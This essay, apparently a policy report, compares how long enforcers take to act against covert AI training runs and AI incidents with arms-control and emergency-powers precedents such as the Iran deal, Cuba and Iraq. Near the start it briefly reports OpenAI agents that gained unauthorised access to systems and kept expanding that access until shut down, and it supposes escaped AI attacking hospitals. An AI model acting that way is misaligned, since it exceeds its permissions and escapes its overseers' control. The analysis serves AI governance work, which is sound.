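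Most of the dates for the Hugging Face attack come from OpenAI, and outsiders have checked only some of the story. For *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt spent a total of six days at OpenAI's offices on behalf of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Almost all their data covered July 7 to 13. According to Redwood Research, where Greenblatt works, the agreement with OpenAI limited them to the agents' behaviour, reasoning and collaboration in the attack, so they didn't examine the decision of June 27 or the speed of the shutdown. The information on those two points is OpenAI's own, though it is fairly credible because it is unflattering to the company.

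Searching for past incidents also takes a lot of computing power. The week before the Australian hearing, OpenAI said it was using about 7,000 AI chips, at a cost of more than $500,000 a day, to search around 50 petabytes of records. OpenAI already held the records, so it could start at any time. An enforcer would first need a right to the records and somewhere to analyse them.

### Why an enforcer would be slower

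In all these cases, developers were stopping their own systems. OpenAI's responders had the passwords, understood the software and could switch off a test without asking anyone outside the company. Nobody locked doors or hid servers from them, and OpenAI had no motive to keep the agents running once it understood what they were doing. In a covert training run, by contrast, the people who know the machines best are trying to keep them on.

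The five and a half hours of July 19 are therefore better read as a rough minimum for an unprepared enforcer than as a forecast. An inspectorate could act on the mere presence of undeclared chips in the furniture importer's warehouse, without reconstructing what hundreds of agents had been doing. But it would have to travel there, get in and make sure that nobody had moved the model.

No court or council had to approve any of these shutdowns, so the cases can't be used to measure how long approval takes. They do show that removing checks doesn't by itself make a response fast. A one-day hearing on July 19 would have added less than a tenth to the time the agents had already spent online. That extra day could still have been very harmful, because the agents were gaining more access by the hour. A day might be far too long to wait if an escaped system could already do serious harm, but if a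 training run had months left, the weeks lost to missed warnings and unsent emails would matter much more than a one-day hearing.

### Deadlines for reporting

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act all require reports of serious AI incidents. How much these requirements help depends on when the reporting period starts as well as how long it lasts. New York's act allows 72 hours. California's allows 15 days, which is also the general limit for serious incidents under the EU's act. In the Medicare case, if the period had started when OpenAI recorded the breach on August 12, a 72-hour deadline would have brought the email forward by 26 days, and a 15-day deadline by 14. Even a duty to report instantly would have saved only 29 of the 83 days, because OpenAI couldn't report the breach before finding it.

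A deadline that starts with discovery also gives companies a reason not to look for incidents. OpenAI's search of old records turned up something embarrassing, and a less careful company could have skipped the search and had nothing to report. Lawmakers could require developers to keep their agents' records and search them regularly, though a search like the one described above would be expensive for a small company.

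Somebody must also decide that an event is serious enough to report. On June 27, OpenAI's staff did not think the agents' behaviour justified stopping a test, so they probably would not have reported it to a regulator. Services Australia rated the Medicare breach as low impact. A rule requiring reports of specific events, such as an agent reaching the internet without permission, would depend less on such judgements, but it would produce many trivial reports.

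According to press coverage that an Australian official quoted in September, OpenAI's own targets are to publish incidents that are "ready for disclosure" within six business days and those needing a minor investigation within 12. If the longer period had started on August 12, the public would have heard about the Medicare incident by August 28, almost four weeks earlier than it did. But OpenAI decides when an incident is ready, so it can decide when the period starts. Australia is considering a mandatory reporting scheme for AI-related cybersecurity incidents, and OpenAI told the inquiry that it would welcome one.

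### The channel between Washington and Beijing

Many of the worst cases for an enforcement regime involve two governments. If an American AI agent broke into a Chinese power company, Beijing might mistake an accident for an attack. A false alarm about a forbidden project could cause similar trouble. On September 25, 2026, after a summit between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, the White House announced a "bilateral communication channel" for AI incidents. The Chinese government confirmed it the next day in almost the same words (ChinaTechNews.com, *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026).

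The announcement left most of the practical work undone. Paul Triolo, an analyst of Chinese technology policy quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, says that both countries would first need to require their large developers to report serious incidents. They would then have to agree on which incidents are serious enough to share, and would probably need technical staff to run the channel. He suggests that one trigger could be an agent gaining unauthorised access to websites in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects a higher threshold, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Under that threshold, neither government would have had to report a breach like the one at Medicare.

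Progress since then has been slow. On November 10, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the two sides had agreed to establish the channel, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19 and promised more cooperation on AI, but The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports no major breakthrough. The next day Trump said he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails". He did not say what they would be or when the two countries would negotiate them, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026).

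Even a well-staffed channel can carry only what a government already knows. Before July 20, Washington could not have told Beijing whose agents were responsible in the Hugging Face case, because OpenAI didn't know. In the Medicare case, a direct line might have saved most of the nine days between OpenAI's email and the call to the prime minister's office, but none of the 83 days before the email. The channel would be more useful once one side had evidence and needed an answer quickly. An American official who suspected a Chinese data centre of hiding a forbidden run could ask for an explanation the same day, and a credible reply might prevent a mistaken strike. But if the suspicion were correct, the call would warn the people inside.

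## What arms control shows about deadlines and delay

OpenAI needed no council's approval for its shutdowns, but governments have argued for eighty years about who may approve or block action against a weapons programme. In June 1946, less than a year after the first atomic bombs, the American financier Bernard Baruch proposed that an international authority own or manage every dangerous nuclear plant and that the great powers lose their veto over punishing violators. "To delay may be to die," he told the United Nations, according to Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946).

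Baruch wanted speed because he thought another country would need several years to build a bomb from scratch, but only 12 months if it seized a working plant, and perhaps much less if it had prepared in secret. He presumed that no country would start a war with a single bomb, which gave the enforcer some extra time. His plan would also have made violations quicker to confirm. Only the authority would have been allowed to run dangerous plants, so inspectors who saw anyone else running one could have called it a violation without working out its purpose.

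Delegates praised the speech, but many privately called the veto clause "unrealistic", according to Time's *International Faces to the Sun*. The UN's Atomic Energy Commission adopted the plan by ten votes to none on December 30, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, as Kihss (1946) reported in *U.N. Commission Adopts Baruch Atom Plan, 10-0*. The plan then needed approval from the Security Council, where the Soviet Union could veto a proposal to limit its own veto, and by early 1947 the plan had failed.

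A softer clause on the veto might not have saved the Baruch Plan, because there were other obstacles. Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* describes a deadlock in which the Americans wanted international controls before they gave up any bombs, and the Soviets wanted the bomb banned before serious talks began. Soviet documents collected in the University of Maryland's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy* suggest that Stalin and his foreign minister, Molotov, did not necessarily think an agreement was possible or even desirable.

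### Deadlines on paper

Later regimes left the great powers their veto in the Security Council but included ways to work around it and time limits on decisions.

| Procedure | Voting rule | Deadline | Actual use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine IAEA inspections | No vote | Detection within one month, three months or one year, depending on the material | Constant, but the IAEA no longer publishes whether it meets these goals |
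| Challenge inspection for chemical weapons | Goes ahead unless three quarters of the Executive Council object | 12 hours to object | Never requested as of 2025 |
| On-site inspection under the nuclear test-ban treaty | At least 30 of 51 Executive Council members must approve | 96 hours to decide | None, because the treaty has never entered into force |
| Access to suspected sites under the 2015 Iran deal | Five of eight members of a Joint Commission can tell Iran how to resolve a dispute | 24 days from the request for access | None publicly known |
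| "Snapback" of UN sanctions on Iran | Sanctions return unless the Security Council votes to keep them lifted | 30 days | Used in 2025 |

The IAEA comes closest to deriving its deadlines from breakout time. It starts with conversion time, the time needed to turn a material into bomb parts. Its *Safeguards Glossary* (2001) gives this as 7 to 10 days for plutonium metal, 1 to 3 weeks for pure plutonium compounds, 1 to 3 months for plutonium in spent fuel, and 3 to 12 months for low-enriched uranium.

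The detection goals allow more time than these estimates. Inspectors aim to detect a diversion within one month for fresh plutonium or highly enriched uranium, three months for material in spent fuel, and a year for low-enriched uranium. A state that took plutonium metal just after an inspection could therefore finish the parts about three weeks before the one-month goal expired. The estimates assume that the state has already built and tested everything else it needs, and they exclude transport and final assembly, so a real project might take longer. But the goals cover only the detection delay, and for plutonium metal the time budget could run out before anyone had confirmed the theft, let alone voted on a response.

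Outsiders can't easily check how often inspectors meet the goals. The IAEA's yearly safeguards report no longer gives those results, according to the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank (FDD 2017).

The IAEA also limits false alarms, usually to a 5 per cent chance or less in its statistical tests of nuclear accounts. That rate is tolerable because an alarm only leads inspectors to recheck the books and the material.

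### Votes that permit and votes that block

The Chemical Weapons Convention's *Article IX Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding* lets any member state demand a challenge inspection anywhere in another member's territory. The Executive Council has 12 hours to stop the inspection, and can do so only if the request is frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the convention. At least 31 of the council's 41 members must object within that time, so the inspection goes ahead if 11 do nothing. The council can keep discussing the case afterwards, but its discussions must not delay the inspection.

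The test-ban treaty puts the burden on supporters of an inspection rather than its opponents. At least 30 council members must approve an inspection within 96 hours of the request, according to the text published by the CTBTO (2022), the organisation preparing to enforce the treaty. If they don't, preparations stop and the request lapses.

Suppose a council of 41 has half a day to decide whether to inspect the furniture importer's warehouse. Eighteen members want an inspection, ten oppose it, and thirteen can't get instructions from their capitals in time. Under the chemical weapons rule, the inspection goes ahead because only ten members have objected. Under a rule as strict as the test-ban treaty's, it fails because it needs about 25 votes in favour. The thirteen members who don't vote have the same effect as supporters under the first rule and as opponents under the second. So when action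 requires a vote in favour, anyone who wants to protect a violator only has to keep the council talking until the deadline.

A vote that can only block action makes harassment easier. An accuser with a few allies on the council could send inspectors through a rival's factories to look for trade secrets. Under the convention, the inspected state may shield sensitive equipment that has nothing to do with chemical weapons, but abuse is mostly dealt with after the inspection, when the council considers whether the accuser abused its right and should pay some of the costs. The test-ban treaty allows harsher penalties, including suspending the accuser's right to request inspections or to sit on the council.

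The test-ban treaty also changes its default once the council has approved an inspection. The inspection then continues past the first progress report, due within 25 days, unless a majority of all council members votes to stop it. This seems a sensible compromise, since an inspection needs broad support to start and a few nervous governments can't then end it.

The 12-hour limit makes the process sound faster than it is, because the other steps take days. Inspectors must give the host country at least 12 hours' notice before they arrive at the border. The convention's detailed rules then allow the host up to 108 hours to take them to the site and negotiate what they may see, for a total of about five days. The test-ban treaty allows the team up to six days from the request just to reach the border. Under both treaties, travel and access take most of the time, so a faster vote would save little.

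No state had requested a challenge inspection by 2025, almost three decades after the chemical weapons treaty took effect, so nobody knows whether the timetable would hold. Governments may fear a retaliatory request or the embarrassment of finding nothing. They have used a milder procedure in the same article of the treaty, which requires a state to answer questions within ten days. In October 2021, 45 countries used it to ask Russia about the poisoning of the opposition leader Alexei Navalny, and Russia replied with questions of its own.

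The OPCW runs the chemical weapons treaty. Its *Executive Council* page says that members usually decide by consensus, although most matters of substance need only a two-thirds majority. Members can act without consensus when they want to, as they did in 2023 when they voted Russia off the council for the first time. But FDD (2024) complains that they had still imposed no consequences for Russia's use of chemical weapons. Russia had no veto at the OPCW, so a lack of will explains this better than the voting rules do.

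### Twenty-four days, thirty days and six years

The 2015 Iran deal gave Iran relief from sanctions in return for limits on its nuclear work. American officials designed the limits to keep Iran about a year away from having enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb. If the IAEA asked to see an undeclared site and Iran refused, the two had 14 days to resolve the dispute. A Joint Commission of Iran, the European Union and six other governments then had seven days to advise on a solution. According to Iran Watch's *How Will Inspections Work in Iran under the Nuclear Deal?*, Iran had the last three days, 22 to 24, to comply.

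Even this timetable depended on votes. The four Western governments and the European Union had exactly the five votes needed to overrule Iran, Russia and China, but only four of those votes remained after the United States left the deal in 2018.

On paper, the 24-day procedure fitted easily within the one-year breakout time, taking less than 7 per cent of it. Critics pointed out that the 24 days began only when the IAEA asked for access. The Algemeiner's *Iran Could Stall IAEA Inspectors More Than 78 Days Under Nuclear Deal* notes that the agency first had to ask Iran for an explanation, and this stage had no time limit. If Iran still refused access after 24 days, the dispute could take another 15 days in the Joint Commission and 15 with foreign ministers. With 30 days for the snapback of sanctions, that makes 84 days, nearly a quarter of the year, not counting the explanation stage. Only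 the IAEA could begin the process, as the Israeli research institute INSS points out, so a government with its own intelligence first had to convince the agency.

As far as is publicly known, nobody has used the 24-day procedure. In January 2020, the IAEA asked to visit two undeclared sites in Iran under its older inspection rules. Iran let the inspectors in that August and September, about seven months later. The rules required access at much shorter notice, but the agency had no way to force its way in.

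The snapback in the Iran nuclear deal handled the veto more cleverly. Under the UN Security Council's *Resolution 2231* (2015), any government in the deal could notify the council that it believed Iran was in serious breach. The council then had 30 days to pass a resolution keeping the sanctions lifted. If it didn't, the old sanctions returned automatically. Russia could veto almost any other council action on Iran, but vetoing this resolution would only have helped bring the sanctions back.

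That design protected enforcement from obstruction but gave hardly any protection against a false accusation. The accuser had to believe that Iran was in breach but didn't have to prove it, and the United States, Britain and France could each veto a resolution that kept the sanctions off. The same vetoes would block any later attempt to undo the decision, and review after the fact is worth little if the accuser can veto the result.

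Britain, France and Germany started the process on August 28, 2025. Only four of the council's 15 members voted to keep the sanctions lifted, and the sanctions returned a month later, as the resolution provided. But an automatic rule still needs governments that will carry it out. Russia and China called the sanctions' return invalid and said they wouldn't recognise it. The United States had tried to restore the sanctions in 2020, after leaving the deal, and most of the council had ignored it.

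The 30 days were also a small part of the delay. Iran began to exceed the deal's limits in July 2019, after the American withdrawal, and the Europeans did not use the mechanism until more than six years later. They could not have waited much longer, because the mechanism was due to expire in October 2025, ten years after the deal took effect. In July 2024, the American secretary of state, Antony Blinken, put Iran's breakout time at one or two weeks. The 30-day procedure had been quick enough when negotiators wrote it, but by then it was too slow. Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, two months before the Europeans sent their notice.

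### Six days in October

The Cuban missile crisis is probably the best-known case of enforcers who took time to think. An American U-2 spy plane photographed Soviet nuclear missile sites in Cuba on October 14, 1962, and President Kennedy saw the pictures on October 16. He and most of his advisers first leaned towards an air strike, but after arguing in secret for six days they chose a naval blockade. The day after Kennedy announced it, the Organization of American States, a regional body, approved it without a dissenting vote. The blockade began on October 24, and four days later the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, agreed to remove the missiles.

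The vote took less than a day partly because Kennedy chose which body would vote. The Soviet Union would have vetoed the blockade in the Security Council, but it had no seat in the regional body, where the United States had a great deal of influence. The vote still gave Kennedy a reason to prefer a measure that neighbouring countries could support in public.

In this case, haste might have been catastrophic. Soviet forces in Cuba were several times larger than American intelligence believed, and they had short-range nuclear weapons that Washington didn't know about. Robert Kennedy, the president's brother and attorney general, wrote in his memoir *Thirteen Days* that a decision forced within 24 hours would have been quite different and much more dangerous.

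The six days also gave Soviet crews time to keep working, and some of the missiles became ready to fire before the crisis ended. Kennedy could accept this because Khrushchev had strong reasons not to use them. The group also needed secrecy to deliberate so calmly, and a duty to disclose the evidence on the first day would have ended that secrecy. The group wasn't an independent check, though, because its members were advisers the president had picked.

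The first missiles had reached Cuba in September, but American officials had kept U-2s away from the west of the island for more than a month because they feared losing one. This delay in gathering evidence was several times as long as the later debate about how to respond to the photographs.

### Thirteen years in North Korea

In 1992, the IAEA found that North Korea was hiding information about how much nuclear material it had produced, according to the Office of Technology Assessment's *Nuclear Safeguards and the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1995), a report for the US Congress. In February 1993, the agency's board demanded access to two suspected waste sites, and North Korea refused. The board declared North Korea in breach on April 1, and on May 11 the Security Council called on it to comply.

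The formal steps from the board's demand to the council's resolution took 75 days. North Korea tested its first nuclear bomb on October 9, 2006, more than 13 years after the demand, so those steps took up about 1.5 per cent of that time. Detection had worked, and the institutions had responded fairly quickly, but the resolution contained no penalties. China opposed sanctions and could have vetoed them. The United States considered bombing the reactor at Yongbyon in 1994 but feared starting a war that would kill huge numbers of people in South Korea.

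This was only partly a failure of will. A 1994 agreement froze the Yongbyon reactor for eight years without a war. But North Korea secretly worked on uranium enrichment during the freeze, and the other governments never settled on what they would do if it restarted the reactor. When it did, around the start of 2003, they had no easy way to stop it. A faster council would hardly have helped, because its members did not want to do what enforcement required.

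### Acting without a vote

Inspectors returned to Iraq in November 2002 after a four-year absence, and they were making progress when the enforcers lost patience. On March 7, 2003, the chief inspector, Hans Blix, told the Security Council that the remaining disarmament tasks would take months, not weeks or years. The United States and its allies invaded on March 20 without the new resolution they had sought. Investigators later found no stockpiles of chemical or biological weapons and no active nuclear programme.

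The evidence was weak, and another few months of inspections would probably have made that clearer. The IAEA had already discredited some of it. In February the United States gave the agency documents about an alleged Iraqi purchase of uranium from Niger, and within about a month the agency told the council that they were forgeries. The United States invaded without waiting for more inspections, and the war and the violence that followed killed well over 100,000 Iraqi civilians.

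The people who wanted to act quickly had some reasons. Iraq had run a large secret nuclear programme before 1991, and the IAEA had missed it even though some of the work took place near sites that its inspectors visited. Iraq also cooperated in 2003 largely because there was an army on its border, and the army couldn't stay there indefinitely. If inspectors depend on the threat of force for access, someone has to pay to maintain that threat while they work, and the earlier formula for review length leaves out this cost.

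Israel acted alone in Syria with much better evidence. In early 2007, its intelligence service obtained photographs of what looked like a nearly finished nuclear reactor in the eastern desert. Israel asked the United States to bomb it. President Bush refused because American analysts were confident that it was a reactor but had little confidence that Syria had a weapons programme. Israel destroyed the building on September 6, 2007. It wanted to strike before the reactor started up, since bombing it afterwards could have spread radioactive material, and that deadline came well before Syria could have built a nuclear weapon.

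The IAEA concluded in May 2011, three years and eight months after the strike, that the building was very likely a reactor that Syria should have declared. Syria caused much of the delay by clearing the site and letting inspectors in only once. But Israel and the United States had also withheld their evidence until after the building was gone, and the agency's director, Mohamed ElBaradei, complained that this made the facts much harder to establish.

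The haste did surprisingly little harm. Syria did not retaliate, perhaps because Israel said nothing in public, which let the Syrian government pretend that nothing important had happened. An enforcer shouldn't count on the same result, because the building stood alone in a desert and its owner was weak and had no nuclear weapons. None of this would be true of a strike on a data centre outside Shanghai or in Virginia.

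One accurate strike and one mistaken invasion are too few cases to show how often unilateral enforcers are right, but they suggest that the quality of the evidence matters more than who votes on it. A council that saw only what the Americans believed in early 2003 might have approved the invasion of Iraq, where the useful check was the inspectors' work on the ground. Even with the Israeli photographs, a council might have refused the strike for fear of war.

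### What inspections reveal to an enemy

Inspections can also fail because they endanger the country that allows them. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman ask why rivals have rarely agreed to limit their arsenals. Two rivals that build equal arsenals end up roughly where they began, only poorer, so both should prefer an agreement to build less.

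Coe and Vaynman's explanation is that monitoring shows a rival that the inspected state is keeping its promises, but also where that state's forces are, how it protects them and how weak it is. If the rival needs to see more than the inspected state can safely show before it will accept a deal, no inspection arrangement will satisfy both, even if neither wants to cheat. Coe and Vaynman find evidence of this problem in Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War, among the great powers between the world wars, and in the Cold War. They estimate that these arms races account for almost 40 per cent of the world's arming over two centuries.

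Iraq shows how the danger arises. In the 1990s, the organisation that hid weapons from inspectors also guarded Saddam Hussein, so inspectors who studied its concealment methods learned how it protected him. In December 1998, the United States and Britain bombed some buildings belonging to his security services. American newspapers reported in 1999 that American intelligence had used the inspectors' equipment to eavesdrop on those services. Saddam later told an FBI interrogator that he had worried more about Iran discovering Iraq's weakness than about how America would react to his refusal of inspectors. If so, he looked guilty partly because he was hiding that he lacked the weapons inspectors were looking for.

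An enforcer that treats refusal as evidence of a violation can easily mistake a government protecting real military secrets for one hiding a forbidden project. The chemical weapons treaty eases this problem by letting the host cover unrelated equipment and offer other proof that it is complying. Negotiating those arrangements takes up much of the 108 hours, so part of the delay is needed to get inspectors in at all.

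The accuser also has secrets to protect. The Bipartisan Policy Center's *Delayed Inspections JCPOA Provisions for IAEA Access to Suspicious Sites* notes that under the Iran deal, the IAEA had to tell Iran the basis for its concerns before it could demand access. This revealed little if the basis was a satellite image, but if it was an engineer at the site, the explanation might have got him killed. Under the same rule, inspectors at the warehouse would have to tell the tenants that a former technician had described the inside of the building. The tenants could probably work out who it was, since there can't be many former technicians.

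The test-ban treaty avoids this risk by excluding evidence from human sources. A request must be based on data from the treaty's own sensors, on technical information such as satellite images, or on both. This rule makes sense for explosions, which shake the ground for thousands of kilometres, but it would keep the technician's report out of the council.

Hiding a source also keeps outsiders from checking what he says. Part of the American case against Iraq in 2003 came from a defector code-named Curveball, who had invented his account of mobile laboratories for biological weapons. German intelligence was handling him and largely kept American officers from questioning him. In the Cuban case, the American ambassador could show the U-2 photographs to the Security Council on October 25 without giving away much, because the Soviets had known about the plane since shooting one down in 1960.

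So the delay that a disclosure rule causes depends heavily on how the enforcer learned of the violation. Officials can show a photograph from a known satellite the same afternoon, but they may need weeks to find other evidence for what a spy told them. The earlier suggestion of sending inspectors to the right building and letting them find their own proof works only if they arrive before the violator removes the evidence.

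### Where the nuclear comparison fails

Plutonium has not become easier to work with, and the IAEA's 2022 glossary gives the same conversion times as the 2001 edition, so an inspection deadline can still be suitable two decades later. AI breakout times would probably keep changing. In the earlier example, threefold yearly gains in algorithms cut a run from 292 days to 32 in two years. A 24-day procedure like Iran's would take up 8 per cent of the longer run and 75 per cent of the shorter one. Negotiators who copy a number of days from a nuclear treaty should therefore expect to revise it almost every year.

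Nuclear institutions have changed their rules much more slowly than that. After the discovery of Iraq's secret programme in 1991, governments took until 1997 to agree on stronger inspection powers, and each country could still choose whether to accept them. Allison and Herzog (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, find this pattern repeatedly. Detection improves in jumps after a crisis, while the technology that helps people hide improves steadily because businesses want it for other reasons. Their paper is about AI that helps states build nuclear weapons, and they present their model as a way to think about the problem, not as a forecast. But the mismatch would be worse if AI itself were the forbidden product, because a threefold yearly gain compounds to more than 700-fold over six years.

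Allison and Herzog also explain why inspectors have concentrated on uranium and plutonium. Making them takes large plants or gives off detectable traces, while the final work on a weapon can happen unnoticed in a small laboratory. Inspectors could concentrate on chips in the same way under an AI agreement, but the number of chips needed for a dangerous model may fall every year, whereas a bomb always needs several kilograms of plutonium.

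Nuclear evidence also lasts longer. Inspectors found uranium particles in the soil nine months after the strike on Syria's reactor, even though Syria had removed the ruins. The test-ban treaty allows inspectors 60 days on site, and up to 70 more if the council agrees, because the traces of an explosion take time to disappear. By contrast, a determined crew could probably load 3,000 chips, housed in about 375 servers, onto lorries within the five days that a chemical weapons inspection allows. Inspectors would find heavy power cables and a lot of cooling equipment, which would be suspicious in an ordinary warehouse but wouldn't prove what the chips had been doing.

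Destroying the building also achieved more in Syria than it would against an AI project, because a reactor can be in only one place and takes years to rebuild. If the tenants of a warehouse have already copied their model to another country, destroying the warehouse may come too late. The enforcer therefore has to act before the first working copy leaves, much as the Israelis wanted to strike before the reactor started.

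AI might be easier to monitor in one respect. A power meter outside a data centre reveals much less about a country's defences than inspectors walking through a presidential palace, so the gap between what a rival needs to see and what a government can safely show may be smaller. But meter readings can't resolve every suspicion, and inspectors who go inside might see military work or learn how to steal a valuable model.

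The nuclear record may be most misleading about what happens when a deadline is missed. Nine states have nuclear weapons, several of them despite other governments' efforts to prevent it. North Korea missed every deadline set for it, and other countries have so far kept it from using its bombs by threatening to retaliate. Baruch's remark about a single bomb turned out to be roughly right, since a new nuclear power does not gain control of the world on the day of its first test. If the first superintelligence gave its owner such control, or if nobody could control it, threats of retaliation would come too late to help. If its advantages built up over several years, other countries would have time to respond after the deadline had passed, as they did with North Korea.

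## Courts and emergency powers: the arguments and the record

Most shutdowns under an AI ban would happen inside a single country, where local police would carry them out and the owner's lawyers could contest them before a local judge. American legal scholars had a similar debate after the attacks of September 11, 2001, over how far judges and legislators should restrain a president who was hunting terrorists. They disagreed partly about time, and several well-known court cases give some idea of how long review takes.

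### The case for staying out of the way

In *Terror in the Balance*, law professors Posner and Vermeule (2007) argue that governments should have wide freedom in emergencies. They argue that judges should accept any measure that has some rational basis, which they admit means almost every measure. They assume that a well-run government has already taken every step that improves security without reducing liberty, so any further gain in security must reduce liberty. They also assume the government will make that trade when a threat appears and reverse it when the threat passes. In their view, a judge could improve on the government's choice only by understanding the threat better, and judges have less information and expertise.

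According to the Washington Examiner's *Executive Action*, Posner and Vermeule accept that a president may abuse his freedom, but think the alternatives are worse because the other branches lack speed, flexibility and expertise. The point about information is more damaging to courts than the point about speed, because a faster hearing wouldn't help a judge who can't tell a true report about the warehouse from a false one.

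In excerpts in Opinio Juris' *Online Symposium* (2007), Posner and Vermeule answer their book's critics. Some critics say that frightened officials overreact. Posner and Vermeule reply that fear can also overcome inertia, and that judges get frightened too. Others worry that majorities will put the burdens of security on minorities, to which they reply that majorities might just as easily demand too much liberty. Still others expect emergency powers to outlast the emergency, but Posner and Vermeule see no evidence of this in the history of American security policy.

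Their argument assumes a well-run government that makes no systematic errors and cares about everybody's welfare. An official who wants to close a competitor's data centre doesn't fit that description, so the argument can cover him only by claiming that judges couldn't catch him anyway. It also assumes that emergencies end. A ban on superintelligence might last for decades, and the suspicion that somebody is hiding a project would last as long, so the government might never feel safe enough to give its powers back.

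### Why nurses read the label twice

Holmes (2009), in *In Case of Emergency*, quotes Posner and Vermeule's warning that "procedural excess can be disastrous" in an emergency, but he begins his own argument with a hospital emergency. His daughter was in a coma, and two nurses rushed in to give her blood. One read the blood type on the bag aloud and the other read the type on the chart, then they swapped and read both again. They used precious time on this check because the wrong blood could have killed her.

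Holmes concludes that urgency is a reason to follow rules. People under pressure fixate on one danger, overlook others and are slow to admit mistakes. Rules they have practised also save time because nobody has to work out who does what. He cites a study in which a five-step checklist cut bloodstream infections in Michigan's intensive care units by two thirds within three months.

Holmes wants rules that tell people what to do, such as washing their hands, when there is no time to consult anyone. For dangers that last months or years, he wants rules about how to decide, such as getting a second opinion before major surgery. He thinks supporters of presidential discretion confuse new dangers with urgent ones. Nuclear terrorism was a new threat, but it would last for decades, so officials had time to consult and to revise their plans.

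By this standard, enforcers should get a second opinion on a covert training run that needs most of a year. If an escaped AI system is already attacking hospitals, staff need a rule they can carry out at once, such as disconnecting the machines it is using.

The hospital story supports a colleague's check more directly than a court's. The second nurse was already in the room, the comparison took a few seconds, and there was only one right answer. A judge who hears about the warehouse has no chart to compare with the technician's story. Existing rules can also block better ones. Holmes mentions in a footnote that a federal office banned the Michigan checklist because it thought the programme violated rights to informed consent.

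### Thinking beforehand

The Harvard professor Elaine Scarry says in an interview with Johnson about her book *Thinking in an Emergency* (2011) that people can act very quickly without giving up deliberation if they deliberate in advance and build the results into laws and procedures. Someone who has prepared may have to invent one step in ten on the spot but has already rehearsed the other nine.

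Legislators could do this for cases like the warehouse by deciding, before an emergency, how many undeclared chips justify a power cut, who may order it and which judge must be on call at night. When the technician walked in, officials would only have to argue about the facts. Legislators would have to revise the threshold often, though, as algorithms improve.

Scarry also defends some delays. In *Thinking in an Emergency*, a review of her book, Hadfield (2011) quotes her answer to people who complain that asking Congress to approve a war slows the country down. Scarry says the Constitution was meant to slow it down. A vote on war takes time so that people can change their minds, whereas a rehearsed procedure saves time. An enforcer would need both kinds of process, perhaps a rehearsed procedure for cutting power at home and a deliberate vote before bombing a data centre abroad.

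In an earlier essay, Scarry disputes the claim that modern weapons leave no time for Congress. By her timeline of September 11, Flight 77 hit the Pentagon 81 minutes after the first sign that hijackers had several planes, and 55 minutes after the plane lost radio contact. The official inquiry later put the crash about eight minutes earlier. No fighter jet reached the plane, although nobody was waiting for a court or a vote. The only successful defence that day came from the passengers of Flight 93, who fought their hijackers.

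Scarry takes this as evidence for a more democratic form of defence. Kahn objects in *Democracy Won't Help* that we can't generalise much from Flight 93, because nobody had a chance to deliberate before the Oklahoma City bombing or the anthrax letters. He is probably right. The timeline of Flight 77 is more useful here because it shows that a government can be slow even when nobody has to approve its response, as OpenAI was in July 2026.

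### Acting first, then counting votes

*The Emergency Constitution* (Ackerman, 2004) would let the president act alone for only one week if the legislature is in session, or two if it isn't. A majority of legislators could then extend the emergency for two or three months. After that, each two-month extension would need a larger vote, first 60 per cent, then 70, then 80. Within about seven and a half months, slightly more than a fifth of the legislators could end the emergency by voting against an extension. The opposition would run the committees that oversee the emergency, which would make it harder for the government to hide its mistakes.

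Ackerman gives judges little to do at the start, because he thinks a country that has just been attacked doesn't have time for serious review. A prosecutor would have to bring each detainee before a judge quickly and state the reasons for the arrest. The detainee couldn't dispute the evidence until 45 or 60 days later. Innocent detainees would receive compensation from the security services' budget, which would give those services a reason to find and release them.

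These ideas suit a power cut quite well. The inspectors could cut the warehouse's power one night and give a judge their reasons the next day, in a closed session if necessary. The hearing would put those reasons on record, so an official with a grudge couldn't invent a better one later. Having to pay compensation would make the inspectors more careful about weak evidence. The power-meter test might cause up to 365 wrongful blackouts a year across a thousand sites, and an inspectorate that had to pay for that many would soon raise its alarm threshold.

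Ackerman also describes the dictators of the Roman Republic, who held emergency powers for at most six months. The consul who appointed a dictator could not choose himself, so he had little reason to exaggerate the danger. About ninety men held the office over three centuries, and none stayed past the limit. Sulla and Caesar later revived the office without the time limit. An AI agency could adapt the appointment rule by never giving the officials who declare a violation control of the seized chips or models, so that they have less to gain from a false alarm.

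Ackerman's scheme depends on the kind of danger, however. Terrorists may kill very large numbers of people, but he does not think they can replace the government of a stable democracy, so he worries most about the powers that remain after an attack. He is less strict when a state is fighting for its survival, and won't rule out even the French constitution's emergency clause, which lets the president take whatever measures the situation requires. People who think superintelligence could kill everyone could use his reasoning to claim those wider powers. But a project with 3,000 chips in a warehouse may be years away from superintelligence, and an official should have to show how close the danger is before getting powers designed for national survival.

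### How fast courts have ruled

The table shows two American rules and three Supreme Court cases. What happened while the judges were deciding matters as much as how long they took.

| Rule or case | While the court decides | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency surveillance | The government is already listening | Application due within 7 days |
| Restraining order without notice | The judge has heard one side and frozen the situation | Up to 14 days, usually renewable once |
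| Pentagon Papers (1971) | *The New York Times* stops publishing | 15 days from first order to final ruling |
| Steel seizure (1952) | The government holds the mills | 21 days to a trial judge's ruling, 55 to the Supreme Court's |
| *Korematsu* (1944) | The army keeps Japanese Americans away from the West Coast | 1,033 days from the president's order |

Under the surveillance law, the attorney general can approve urgent wiretaps on suspected foreign agents, but must inform a judge at the time and apply to a special court within seven days. If the court refuses, the surveillance must stop, and the government generally can't use the results as evidence. Congress originally allowed 24 hours for the application, then extended this to 72 hours in 2001 and seven days in 2008. Both changes gave the executive more time, as Posner and Vermeule's critics would predict, but one rule is weak evidence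 for that pattern.

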